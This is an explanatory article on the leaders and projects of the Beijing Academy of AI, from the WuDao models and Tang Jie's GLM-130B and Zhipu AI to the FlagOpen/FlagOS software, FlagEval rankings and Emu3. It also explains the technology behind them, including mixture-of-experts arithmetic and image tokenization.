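# Research leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI, from WuDao to FlagOpen

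## What is the Beijing Academy of AI, and who has directed its research?

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), known in Chinese as Zhiyuan for short, is a non-profit research laboratory that opened in Beijing in November 2018. In 2021 it released WuDao, a family of large AI models, under the direction of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who is now chief scientist of the company Zhipu AI. Later leaders turned to open-source software for building and testing models (the FlagOpen programme and the FlagEval evaluation system) and to Emu, a line of models that handle text, images and video in one network. Several BAAI researchers became leading figures in Chinese AI companies. 罗 (2026) recalled in *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*, a report for the Beijing News, that people in China once called BAAI the Whampoa of large models for this reason, a reference to the military academy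 that trained a generation of Chinese officers.

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to 华 (2021) in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a report from the Science and Technology Daily. Parameter count measures a model's size, but alone it is a poor guide to quality.

Next-token prediction is the usual way to set a language model's parameters. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It minimises the sum of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) over every position t in the text. A position where the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to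 the sum, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. Emu is based on the idea that images and video can go through the same procedure once software has turned them into tokens.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can, but BAAI's leaders have used the term in different senses.

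### Founding, money and legal status

Beijing's science and technology commission launched BAAI with Haidian, the district where Peking University and Tsinghua University are located, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. The science minister, Wang Zhigang, and the mayor, Chen Jining, witnessed the founding on 14 November 2018, Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*. BAAI was the city's third institute of its kind, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. The city issued an action plan for AI the same day, and Xinhua covered both in *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018).

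According to a spring 2019 report on the news site Huanqiu (环球网), Beijing's science commission gave BAAI 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019 combined (about $50 million at the time), and Haidian helped with office space and policies for attracting talent. BAAI brought together Peking University and Tsinghua University with the companies Baidu, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Megvii and Meituan, according to the same report.

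The fairest short description of BAAI is probably "city-backed non-profit". BAAI describes itself as "a private non-profit organization", while The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* calls it state-run, and each description leaves something out. Its official category is "new-type research and development institution", which Beijing created rules for in 2018. An institute with that status can be private in legal form and still owe its existence and its first two years of funding to a city government. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's first director, said on 环球网 in 2019 that BAAI was using the status to give targeted support to selected scientists while leaving the rights of their universities and companies as they were.

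In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send the foreign organisations on this list any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department said it added BAAI because the institute had allegedly developed technology for military purposes. Establishing who owns or runs BAAI would not settle that allegation, which concerns the purpose of its work.

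People employed by other institutions have done most of BAAI's scientific work. BAAI had about 100 employees in 2023, but in its first three years it helped publish more than 1,470 papers and obtained 44 patents, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Synced (2021) reported that more than 100 scientists from Peking University, Tsinghua and other institutions worked on the first WuDao release alone.

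### Work that universities cannot do and companies will not

BAAI's leaders describe its purpose as doing "what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do." Huang used the phrase in a 2025 interview with the Beijing News, which is summarised in *Huang Tiejun* (2025) by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. He meant "0-to-1" work, which introduces new ideas rather than improving existing ones, and he called the companies that came out of BAAI a by-product. His successor, Wang Zhongyuan, repeated the phrase in *AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我* (2026), a November 2026 interview with the newspaper's business desk, 贝壳财经. He added that BAAI hands a project to the market once it is mature enough that a company would run it better.

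Language models are the main example. Wang told 罗 in June 2026 that BAAI had finished exploring them two years earlier and had left them to firms such as Zhipu. The institute's main interest had become world models, which predict how the state of the world will change. He also acknowledged that BAAI had been a follower in the language-model period. That weakens the slogan a little, since OpenAI, which BAAI followed, was already building such models outside any university. The slogan holds up better within China, since Synced described WuDao 1.0 as the country's first home-grown system on that scale.

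World models are an even looser fit, because many companies want to build them. At its June 2026 conference, BAAI sorted the existing approaches into four groups. The examples in the account by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), included Sora, Seedance and World Labs' Marble, all company products. Wang replies that most of what the industry sells as world models is video generation, or video combined with data about actions, and that a true world model would predict the next physical state. Anyone who accepts his definition can accept that BAAI is doing something companies have neglected, but researchers in the field have not agreed on a definition.

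BAAI now has a formal route for handing work over to companies. On 26 October 2026 it held the first investor presentation of a start-up programme meant mainly for its own scholars. Five projects took part, according to 中华网's *源创计划首期路演* (2026), a report published on the portal China.com. They included a memory-chip venture and a firm that plans to use world models to put robots to work in hazardous settings. Wang told 贝壳财经 that the companies BAAI has incubated bring it new research funds. He also said that BAAI's resources are genuinely limited, which may be as good an explanation as any principle for why it leaves language models to industry.

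### How authority is divided

A council headed by a chairman leads BAAI. Under the council, a director runs the institute and is responsible for it. Wang compared this arrangement to the early OpenAI, also a non-profit, and said that BAAI had declined to follow OpenAI into commerce. The director's title (*yuanzhang*) has several English translations, so Huang appears as "first dean" in one place and "former president" in another for the same job.

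Public events give some idea of how the roles are split. When BAAI released WuDao 2.0 in June 2021, the chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, made the strategic case for large models and Tang explained the model. In June 2026 the chairman opened the annual conference and the director presented the year's research. It is harder to tell from outside how much the council influences the choice of research.

The academy's vice presidents each oversee particular areas of its work. In spring 2019 Tang, already a vice president, announced a plan for joint laboratories with companies and universities. The first partner was the computer-vision company Megvii, and the laboratory's first product was Objects365, a dataset of more than 600,000 images with 10 million boxes marking objects of 365 kinds. Under the plan's generous terms, the institution that did the work in a joint laboratory owned all the results, whereas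 most such agreements divide them.

The scientists who lead projects have had considerable freedom, at least on paper. At the same 2019 event, Huang presented the BAAI Scholars programme, which had four grades, from chief scientist to young scientist, and planned to select 100 people that year. He said BAAI would give the scholars their money as a lump sum and let them decide on technical direction, staff and spending. According to 环球网, he wanted to find the best people and give them funds to use as they chose.

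Many of these people kept their university posts, and some had companies too. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University did both. The university lists him as BAAI's chief scientist of machine learning from 2021 and as co-founder and chief scientist of the company RealAI from 2018. Yang Yaodong is an assistant professor at Peking University and BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of large language models, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*. A BAAI title therefore does not imply a full-time job there, which makes it hard to separate BAAI's achievements from those of a university, most of all for WuDao.

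### Who held which post

| Person | Post at BAAI | Dates | Main project or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Hongjiang | Chairman | Start and end unknown; in post June 2021, still listed December 2023 | Head of the council during WuDao |
| Huang Tiejun | Director | November 2018 to early 2024 | BAAI Scholars programme |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman | Start unknown; in post June 2026 | Head of the council |
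| Wang Zhongyuan | Director | Early 2024 to the present; in post November 2026 | WuJie models, world models |
| Tang Jie | Vice president, by 2021 academic vice president | Start unknown, in post spring 2019; end unknown, last dated mention September 2021 | WuDao |
| Lin Yonghua | Vice president and chief engineer | Start unknown; in post 2025, late 2026 unconfirmed | FlagOpen, FlagEval |
| Yang Yang | Vice president | Start unknown; in post October 2026 | Start-up programme for scholars |
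| Wang Xinlong | Research lead | Dates unknown | Emu |

Zhang came to BAAI from industry. He had been a distinguished scientist at Microsoft and chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and he founded its cloud business. It is unclear when his chairmanship of BAAI ended. In December 2023, the Singapore Conference on AI listed him as BAAI's chairman in the heading of *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), but the biography below it describes him as chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee. Tsinghua University's *Visiting Professor* refers to his BAAI chairmanship in the past tense. Huang, who headed a computer science department at Peking University when he became director, was chairman by June 2026, when Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026) gave his title as "Chairman of the BAAI Board of Directors".

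Wang Zhongyuan took over as director in early 2024. LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan*, a directory entry, dates the appointment to February and is also the source for much of his earlier career, so the finer details call for some caution. According to the entry, he took all his degrees at Renmin University of China and then worked at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, where by his own account he spent more than six years. At Facebook he built a service that linked names in text to the things they refer to. At Meituan, the delivery company, he led the construction of a large knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them) about food and entertainment. From 2020 he was a technical vice president at the video company Kuaishou, in charge of five departments.

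He has explained his move to BAAI with a story from 2023. GPT-4 had just come out, and he was showing a primary-school class how it could write essays and solve mathematics problems when a girl asked what was left for children to learn if AI could do everything. He told 贝壳财经 that the question made him consider his own role in a change that might last decades, and that he returned to research to advance the technology and help keep it beneficial.

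Lin Yonghua had also made her career in industry, as director of IBM Research China. According to PyTorch Day China in 2025, she was responsible at BAAI for general technology for large models, research on AI systems, open-source work and cooperation with industry, and chaired an international standards group on evaluating large models. With Wang as director and Lin as chief engineer, people from company laboratories held two of BAAI's most senior posts. In the WuDao years, a Peking University professor had been director and a Tsinghua professor had led the largest project.

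Tang's dates are the least certain of any senior figure's. He was a vice president within about six months of the founding, and may have been one from the start. His title included the word "academic" by March 2021, when Synced reported on WuDao 1.0; Tsinghua University called the post "vice director of academics" that year. *World Internet Conference 2021* (2021), a blog post, describes him speaking as a BAAI vice president on 27 September 2021, but it is a weak source for his last known appearance in the role. It is also unclear whether anyone took over the academic title after him, since neither Lin nor Yang Yang uses it.

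## What did Tang Jie build with WuDao, and where did its researchers go?

Tang Jie started the WuDao project in September or October 2020, a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3. He told Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, that he had wanted since 2018 to train a model on all the data in the world. Alan Thompson's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022) reproduces the full interview, in which Tang speaks candidly about WuDao.

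### The releases of 2021

BAAI announced the Wen Hui model on 11 January 2021 and presented it again in March as one of the four models in WuDao 1.0. That is probably why some sources date the first release to January and others to March. WuDao 2.0 followed on 1 June, the first day of BAAI's annual conference, according to Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021).

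The March figures below come from Synced's *China's GPT-3?* (2021) and the later ones from Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

| Branch | Purpose | March 2021 | Later in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | Understanding Chinese and English text | 2.6 billion parameters | A model of 198 billion parameters |
| Wen Lan | Matching pictures with text | 1 billion parameters, 50 million image-text pairs | 650 million image-text pairs |
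| Wen Hui | Reasoning, and generating text and images | 11.3 billion parameters | Work on the model of 1.75 trillion parameters |
| Wen Su | Predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules | 100 gigabytes of protein data | No figure given |

Tang led the whole project. Neither account names a head for any of the four branches, which seem to have been only loosely separated, since Synced lists FastMoE, the software behind the largest model, under Wen Su, while Tsinghua lists it under Wen Hui.

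Wen Hui also produced the General Language Model (GLM), a training method that has outlasted the rest of WuDao. Zhipu still names its models after it. GLM is a variation on next-token prediction. The training software cuts stretches out of a text, and the model fills each gap one token at a time, using the words on both sides. A GPT model uses only the words that come before. Tang wanted one model that could both understand and produce text well, because Google's BERT, which reads in both directions, was better at understanding it and GPT was better at producing it.

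### How a mixture of experts reaches 1.75 trillion parameters

The largest WuDao model was a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of input. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the steps. A small network called the gate gives every expert a score for the incoming token. The software then runs only the k experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds the results:

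y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the input, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its score. Because the scores enter the final output, training can improve the gate along with the experts.

Suppose a model has 100 experts of 1 billion parameters each, plus 5 billion shared parameters that every token passes through, and that two experts are active at a time. The model stores 100 + 5 = 105 billion parameters, but each token uses only 2 + 5 = 7 billion. Now raise the number of experts to 1,745. Storage grows to 1.75 trillion parameters, which is WuDao's figure, and a token still uses 7 billion. (Real models have separate sets of experts in many of their layers, but the same arithmetic applies.)

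GPT-3 is a dense model, which means that it uses all 175 billion of its parameters for every token. The enlarged toy model therefore stores ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses a twenty-fifth as many for each token. When BAAI called WuDao 2.0 ten times the size of GPT-3, it was comparing only the number of parameters each model stores.

The number of parameters WuDao used per token is unknown. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from Tang's group, reported that WuDao had 480 experts but did not give the number active at once. Google's Switch Transformer is a fairer comparison because it was also a mixture of experts. It had 1.6 trillion parameters, so WuDao was about 9% larger.

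The extra parameters can help. Jiaao He and colleagues trained a language model with 96 experts per layer and found that it did better than an ordinary model that needed the same amount of computation. But the gain is much smaller than the parameter count suggests, and Tang said in Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) that a mixture of experts with more parameters was not guaranteed to perform better.

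FastMoE was a real contribution because the only earlier system that could train mixture-of-experts models at scale depended on Google's own chips and software. FastMoE worked with ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and PyTorch, the open-source framework that many researchers already used, and it was free to download. It spread the experts over many machines, so a larger cluster could hold a larger model. But tokens had to be sent to whichever machine held their experts, and this communication slowed training. In the paper's test, going from two GPUs to eight raised throughput only two and a half times.

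Tsinghua University advertised FastMoE as 47 times faster than a simple PyTorch version, but Jiaao He, its main developer, told Zeta Alpha that this was the gain over processing tokens one by one, a very slow baseline. Tang told Smith that FastMoE was also much faster than Google's system, but the speed test in the paper compares it with an earlier PyTorch program, not Google's system.

### What outsiders could check

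Tang told Smith that the training data included 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and 2 terabytes of images. Du (2021) reported in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that at the June launch BAAI claimed a series of wins over American models. BAAI said WuDao's models had beaten OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching pictures with English text on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. It also said CogView, the part of WuDao that generated pictures, had beaten OpenAI's DALL-E.

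CogView turned pictures into tokens and learned to predict those tokens from a text description. It could also run in reverse and write a caption for a picture, which let it rank its own pictures by how well they matched the original request. Tang said that the code was public and that anyone could try the online demonstration, as long as they wrote in Chinese.

The language claims were much weaker. Tang said his team had never compared WuDao with GPT-3 because it could not get access to OpenAI's model. According to Synced, Wen Yuan had performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese-language tasks in March 2021, but it is unclear how anyone made that comparison if the team could not run GPT-3.

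The public also could not test the largest model. BAAI had released more than 20 smaller ones, but Tang said that hosting the full system would cost too much, and partner companies copied it onto hard disks instead. Some of the code also stayed closed because it ran only on the Sunway supercomputer used for the largest training runs. The claim of 1.75 trillion parameters is believable, given FastMoE and the Sunway machine, but BAAI never gave outsiders the means to find out whether the model was better than GPT-3.

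Tang also told Smith that the team had trained a model of 100 trillion parameters in June 2021, though not to convergence, the point at which further training brings little improvement. He presented this as proof that the team could train a model that large. Related work makes his claim plausible. The Decoder's *China researches brain-scale AI* describes a test on the new Sunway machine in which researchers trained a model of 1.93 trillion parameters and showed that their software could handle 174 trillion. Such a test measures the machine and the software, and gives no evidence that a model of that size would perform well.

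### A professor, a vice president and a founder

Zhipu AI is older than WuDao. Chang and Li (2025), in DIGITIMES Asia, date its establishment to 11 June 2019, more than a year before the WuDao project began. Tsinghua's 2021 article presents Zhipu as a start-up that Tang and his team had created to develop WuDao's uses, which can give the impression that Tang built WuDao at BAAI and then left to found the company.

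The company grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. Tang earned his doctorate there in 2006 and built AMiner, a search engine for academic research. According to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026), he met his two co-founders in the same group. Zhang Peng, who had joined after his master's degree in 2005, became chief executive. Liu Debing, who arrived as a senior engineer in 2013, became chairman and looks after the company's finances. Tang became chief scientist, in charge of technology. No shareholder has sole control, but Chang and Li say Tang and Liu effectively control the company.

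Tang's slides in Tsinghua University's *Super intelligence* date the start of a five-year plan for large "cognitive" models to 2019 as well. He was already a vice president of BAAI that spring. So from June 2019 until at least September 2021, he was a Tsinghua professor, a senior officer of BAAI and the founder of a company with an interest in the same technology.

In March 2021 BAAI was discussing uses of WuDao with several companies, including Zhipu, so Tang was affiliated with both parties. In June, BAAI, Zhipu and the chatbot company Xiaoice presented Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on WuDao 2.0, and Tang's department at Tsinghua enrolled it. Tsinghua's article disclosed all three of his affiliations, but the overlap makes it hard to tell which institution owned the ideas or which one paid for them.

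Tang's move from BAAI to Zhipu has no clear date. The best evidence is the affiliations on his group's papers. *FastMoE*, from March 2021, lists Tang and his student Aohan Zeng under Tsinghua and BAAI. *GLM-130B*, from October 2022, lists Tsinghua and Zhipu but not BAAI.

### GLM-130B and the break with WuDao

Tang's group conceived GLM-130B at a meeting in December 2021, and it reversed several of WuDao's choices. Zeng and colleagues contrasted WuDao's largest model, which was sparse, with GLM-130B, which would be dense, accurate in both Chinese and English, and open for anyone to download.

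WuDao had been too big for BAAI to host. The group wanted GLM-130B to be small enough for a university laboratory, so they chose a size that would fit on one server with eight GPUs of 40 gigabytes each. At two bytes per parameter, its 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, while a model of GPT-3's size would need 350 gigabytes and would not fit. The group later compressed the parameters to half a byte each, with almost no loss of accuracy, so that the model could run on four consumer graphics cards.

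Training it was difficult. More than 30 early attempts failed, often because the model's error suddenly jumped and the run collapsed. The group traced many of the jumps to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Its gradients, the signals that determine how far training moves each parameter, were far larger than those elsewhere in the network. They replaced each embedding e with

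αe + (1 − α) · stop(e)

where "stop" means that training treats that copy of e as a constant. The two terms add up to e, so the model's output stays the same, but only a fraction α of the gradient gets through. Setting α to 0.1 removed most of the jumps.

GLM-130B performed well but did not clearly beat GPT-3. It scored 80.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, 5 points better than GPT-3. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it led by only 0.9 points. On Natural Questions, which tests recall of facts, it scored 11.7% against GPT-3's 14.6%, and the group suspected that it had been trained on too little English text. The group published the model, the code and the training logs, so other researchers could check the results.

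Zeng and colleagues recalled in the paper that no organisation had been willing to sponsor such a large project and then give the result away, which also helps to explain why the work moved to a company. Zhipu agreed to do so on 26 April 2022. It paid for 96 servers with eight GPUs each, and training ran from 6 May to 3 July.

In a July 2026 letter to Zhipu's staff, Tang overstated how far GLM-130B preceded ChatGPT, putting the gap at a year and a half. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, about five months after GLM-130B finished training and less than a year after the group first had the idea for the model.

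Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It raised about HK$4.3 billion and set aside 70% for research on large models, according to Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park where it has an office. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the share price put the company's value at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had lost $329 million, about 12 times its revenue of $27.3 million.

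Investors were not put off. The news site 36氪, which published Tang's letter, reported that the company's market value had passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026, nearly three times Baidu's. That month Zhipu announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai to raise up to 15 billion yuan, more than double what it had raised in Hong Kong, according to *Knowledge Atlas Eyes Shanghai's Nasdaq-Style STAR Market After Recent Hong Kong Listing* (2026). (Knowledge Atlas is Zhipu's listed name.)

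### The other founders

Yang Zhilin, now chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, co-authored *FastMoE*. The paper lists his affiliation as the company Recurrent AI, so he too was already in industry. Two days after Zhipu's listing, he and Tang both gave keynotes at a conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted in Beijing, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

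Liu Zhiyuan, of Tsinghua's language-processing group, founded ModelBest. He was also a technical adviser on GLM-130B in 2022, so the WuDao researchers did not divide cleanly into competing groups. Wang He, who founded the robotics company Galbot, belongs to a later group at BAAI.

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, named two more people, Chen Boyuan and Wang Pengwei, in his November 2026 interview with 贝壳财经. It is unclear what either did at BAAI or does now. The director said he was happy for all these people whether they stayed to do research or took their results to a company, so the two may not have left.

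### Incubator or stepping stone?

The interviewer asked Wang Zhongyuan whether it was a pity to lose such people. He replied that BAAI exists to give young researchers a place to grow and does not need credit for what they do next. He called this the "Zhiyuan model". He also said the most important thing he had learned in the job was to let talented people go rather than insist that they stay.

This is a fair description of BAAI in 2026, but it does not fit the BAAI of 2021 very well. According to Du, the institute planned at the launch of WuDao 2.0 to gather its models into a platform that it might commercialise the following year, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Huang Tiejun, then the director, said the institute was building big models because only the few biggest and best would ever reach the market. Tang told Smith that he meant to follow OpenAI, then match it, and finally build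 the best models in the world. These leaders evidently expected to keep competing, so handing language models over to companies looks more like a sensible response to events than the original purpose.

BAAI's limited resources, which Wang Zhongyuan has acknowledged, probably explain more. He described the institute as caught between universities, which have the talent, and companies, which have the money. The history of GLM-130B supports him, because the group that had built WuDao looked for computing power and found it at Zhipu. A non-profit that could not afford to host its own largest model in 2021 was unlikely to keep pace with companies that could raise billions.

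Saying that BAAI "incubated" some of these companies also overstates its role. 贝壳财经 lists Zhipu and Moonshot among the firms that BAAI incubated, while Caixin Global describes Zhipu as incubated at Tsinghua. Tsinghua has the better claim, because Zhipu's founders met there and the company existed before WuDao did. BAAI gave Tang a team of more than 100 people from several institutions, access to a supercomputer, and a reason for them all to work on one project. In his July 2026 letter, Tang credited WuDao with persuading several hundred scientists that large models were worth pursuing, and said that Zhipu's investments had then helped a generation of founders get started.

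## Who led the work after WuDao, and what did FlagOpen, FlagEval and Emu produce?

After WuDao, BAAI stopped competing to build the largest model. It worked instead on software that other people's models could use, ways of testing those models, and a smaller family of its own that handled pictures and video as well as text. As director, Huang Tiejun made the early case for open software, and Lin Yonghua, the chief engineer, later argued for a software layer that all AI chips could share. Wang Zhongyuan, director from 2024, said AI research should move on from language to the physical world.

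BAAI released WuDao 3.0 in June 2023 as a collection of smaller systems. According to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, it consisted of the Aquila language models, the Emu image model and the FlagEval testing system, all open source. A year later Wang Zhongyuan launched another set of open models and tools. Jiang (2024), in the South China Morning Post, presented the launch as part of China's effort to advance while the United States restricted its access to technology.

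The 2024 set included BGE, a series of models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. A chatbot can use BGE to look up a fact instead of relying on what it learned in training. Synced (2024) reported that BAAI had produced three rounds of BGE models since August 2023. By June 2026, BAAI had released more than 200 open models and counted over a billion downloads, according to 雷峰网. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of users must be far smaller.

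### A Linux for large models

BAAI launched FlagOpen on 28 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. FlagOpen combined algorithms, data, tools and evaluation, as Cheng (2023) reported in *China to launch large-scale model systems amid ChatGPT boom*. It was part of a science ministry project begun in 2021, so the plan predated the excitement about ChatGPT.

Huang wanted FlagOpen to become the Linux of large models. Linux is a free operating system that many competing companies use and help to write. He contrasted Linux with Android, which is also open source but which Google largely controls. He said ChatGPT was only the visible part of a much larger technical system, and that China needed the whole system if it wanted applications like ChatGPT.

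The comparison was ambitious for a programme that one city-backed laboratory had started. More than 30 universities and research institutes had joined by the launch, but that number doesn't show how many helped maintain the code. FlagOS, the part of the programme that runs models on different chips, has come closest to Huang's idea. CCTV+'s *China-AI Open-source System/Release* (2026) credits 23 institutions with developing version 2.0, released on 27 March 2026.

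Lin argued for FlagOS at that launch. She said China now has many AI chips, but each has its own architecture and software, so a model that runs on one will not easily run on another. She wanted an open layer between the chips and the models that every chip maker and model developer could share. BAAI also signed a cooperation agreement with the Eclipse Foundation, a European non-profit that supports open-source projects.

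### How FlagOS connects models to chips

Suppose developers want to run 10 models on 32 kinds of chip. Adapting each model to each chip separately takes 320 adaptations (10 × 32). With a common layer, each model and each chip needs only one connection to the layer, for a total of 42 (10 + 32). Adding an eleventh model would take 32 more adaptations without the layer, or one more connection with it.

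The FlagOS documentation describes the layer's parts. A model's calculations break down into operators, routines for single steps such as multiplying two matrices. Most developers write models in PyTorch, which normally runs these steps using code for Nvidia's chips. FlagGems, a library of operators, replaces that code with its own versions in Triton, a programming language that can work with chips from different makers. A compiler, FlagTree, translates the Triton code into instructions for each chip. FlagCX moves data between chips, and FlagScale divides the work of training or running a large model among them. Plugins connect these parts to tools developers already use, such as vLLM, which runs language models.

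One result is a version of GLM-5.2, a model from Tang Jie's company Zhipu, for chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The FlagOS project has published it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Zhipu is thus among the companies whose models benefit from the software BAAI turned to after WuDao.

FlagOS 2.1 supported 32 chips from 18 makers in June 2026, and BAAI said no comparable software covered more. It had over 600 operators, 80 member organisations and 375,000 downloads. The compiler worked with chips from all 18 makers, but the communication library worked with those from only 12, which matters for the largest models because they have to run across many chips at once. The 42 connections also involve different amounts of work, because connecting a new chip means getting hundreds of operators to run correctly and fast on it.

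The outside evidence is encouraging but limited. A PyTorch working group accepted FlagGems into the framework's official ecosystem in June 2025. PyTorch (2025) published benchmarks in which most of the 180 or so operators ran about as fast as PyTorch's own and a few ran considerably faster, though the project itself appears to have made the measurements. *Trident* (2026), a paper on reducing the delays around Triton programs, used 21 FlagGems operators in its tests and described the library as widely used. Those tests ran on Nvidia's H800, but FlagOS exists mainly to make other companies' chips usable, and neither source reports how fast it is on those chips.

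### FlagEval and the problem of ranking one's rivals

FlagEval, the evaluation part of FlagOpen, tests language models and models that answer questions about pictures, generate pictures or video, or match pictures with text. The team has tested hundreds of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of material, such as text and pictures.

FlagEval's day-to-day leadership is harder to establish than Emu's. Lin is the senior BAAI executive most closely linked with evaluation. The team's 2025 paper on comparing models lists Zheng Jing-Shu and Xuan Richeng first and Yang Xi last, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

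Fixed tests work well for questions with a right answer, but are less useful for deciding which of two stories or pictures is better. In *FlagEval-Arena*, Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe a platform where people compare two models' outputs side by side. They modelled it on LM Arena, a well-known American site, but wrote their own software to add new features. It covers text-to-image and text-to-video systems as well as chatbots. The team aimed it at Chinese users, included more Chinese models, and wanted more everyday requests from people outside the technical community.

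LM Arena turns votes into scores with a formula that gives model A this chance of beating model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives A about a 64% chance. The site adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the votes as well as possible.

This kind of score depends on who votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B in Chinese and 45% in English. On a site where 80% of requests are in Chinese, A wins 57% of the time and ranks above B. On a site where only 10% are in Chinese, A wins 46.5% and ranks below B. Zheng and colleagues found that their results differed from LM Arena's. Both rankings can be right, and a Chinese company choosing a chatbot for its customers would have good reason to prefer the one from Zheng and colleagues.

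Voters' habits also distort such rankings. *Letting Large Models Debate*, a Hugging Face article about another BAAI platform, FlagEval Debate, warns that people often vote for a familiar style or format instead of judging the content. The platform has models argue against each other so that viewers can see how well each one reasons. This should expose some weak answers that look good, but it may also reward models for being persuasive even when they are wrong.

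A more awkward problem is that BAAI also builds models. The WuDao 3.0 release included both the testing system and two families of models it could test. The staff overlap too. He Zheqi and Yang Xi, who co-wrote the FlagEval-Arena paper with six others, are also listed as contributors to Emu3, and Lin was one of Emu3's senior leads. Whoever runs a comparison site decides which models to include, which versions to test and which votes to discard as spam. Each decision can move a model up or down, though none of this means that anyone has skewed a ranking.

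The conflict of interest is probably smaller for chatbots than it was in 2023, because BAAI has left language models to companies, though it has ties to some of the companies whose chatbots it ranks. The conflict remains for image generation, where Emu competes directly. If BAAI published the votes and its rules for discarding them, other researchers could recalculate the scores, which would help more than any assurance of independence.

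### How Emu turns pictures and video into tokens

Wang Xinlong led the Emu3 project, with Wang Zhongyuan, Lin and Huang as senior leads. The first two generations of Emu combined a language model with a diffusion model, the kind of system behind most image generators, but Emu3 does not use one. BAAI announced Emu3 in June 2024, and Wang Xinlong, Zhang Xiaosong and colleagues (2024) described its design in *Emu3* that September.

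A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, working on the whole picture at once, until an image emerges that fits the request. It usually needs a separate network to interpret the words. Emu3 instead generates a picture one token at a time, the way a chatbot generates a sentence.

First, a network called the vision tokenizer compresses the picture. It reduces each block of 8 by 8 pixels to a short list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest match from a fixed "codebook" of 32,768 entries. That entry's number is the token. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 64 rows of 64 blocks, so it becomes 4,096 tokens. Choosing among 32,768 entries takes 15 bits, so the tokens fill about 7.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. A second network turns the tokens back into a picture, with some loss of detail.

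For video, the tokenizer also compresses across time, so four frames take up the same 4,096 tokens as one picture. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or 30 groups of four, which take up 122,880 tokens. Emu3 can take in 131,072 tokens at once, so a five-second clip just fits.

Next, the training software joins the caption, a plain-text note of the picture's size, and the picture's tokens into one sequence, in that order. The picture's tokens run row by row, with markers at the end of each row and frame. The network learns to predict each token from those before it, as a language model does. For some of the data, the caption comes after the picture, which teaches the model to describe pictures.

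The training objective is the usual one with a small change:

minimise the sum of −w_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The weight w_t is 1 for text and 0.5 for vision. Without it, a picture's 4,096 tokens would dominate the few dozen words of its caption.

### What Emu3 achieved

Emu3 has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than WuDao's 1.75 trillion, and BAAI trained it from scratch. To caption the training images, BAAI first used OpenAI's GPT-4V to generate about a million captions. It then trained its own captioning model on those captions and used that model to caption the remaining images.

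Emu3's results were good for such a simple design, though less sweeping than the paper's subtitle, "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", suggests. Three people judged the output for each of 100 requests, and Emu3 did better than the open diffusion model SDXL and about as well as DALL-E 3. On GenEval, an automated test of whether a picture matches its description, Emu3 scored 0.66, compared with 0.55 for SDXL, 0.67 for DALL-E 3 and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3. Emu3's lead over SDXL is partly due to another model expanding the short test prompts, which was also done for DALL-E 3 but not for SDXL.

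Emu3 had mixed results on image understanding compared with LLaVA-1.6, a popular open model. It scored much higher on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images (687 against 532), but lower on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding (58.5 against 67.4).

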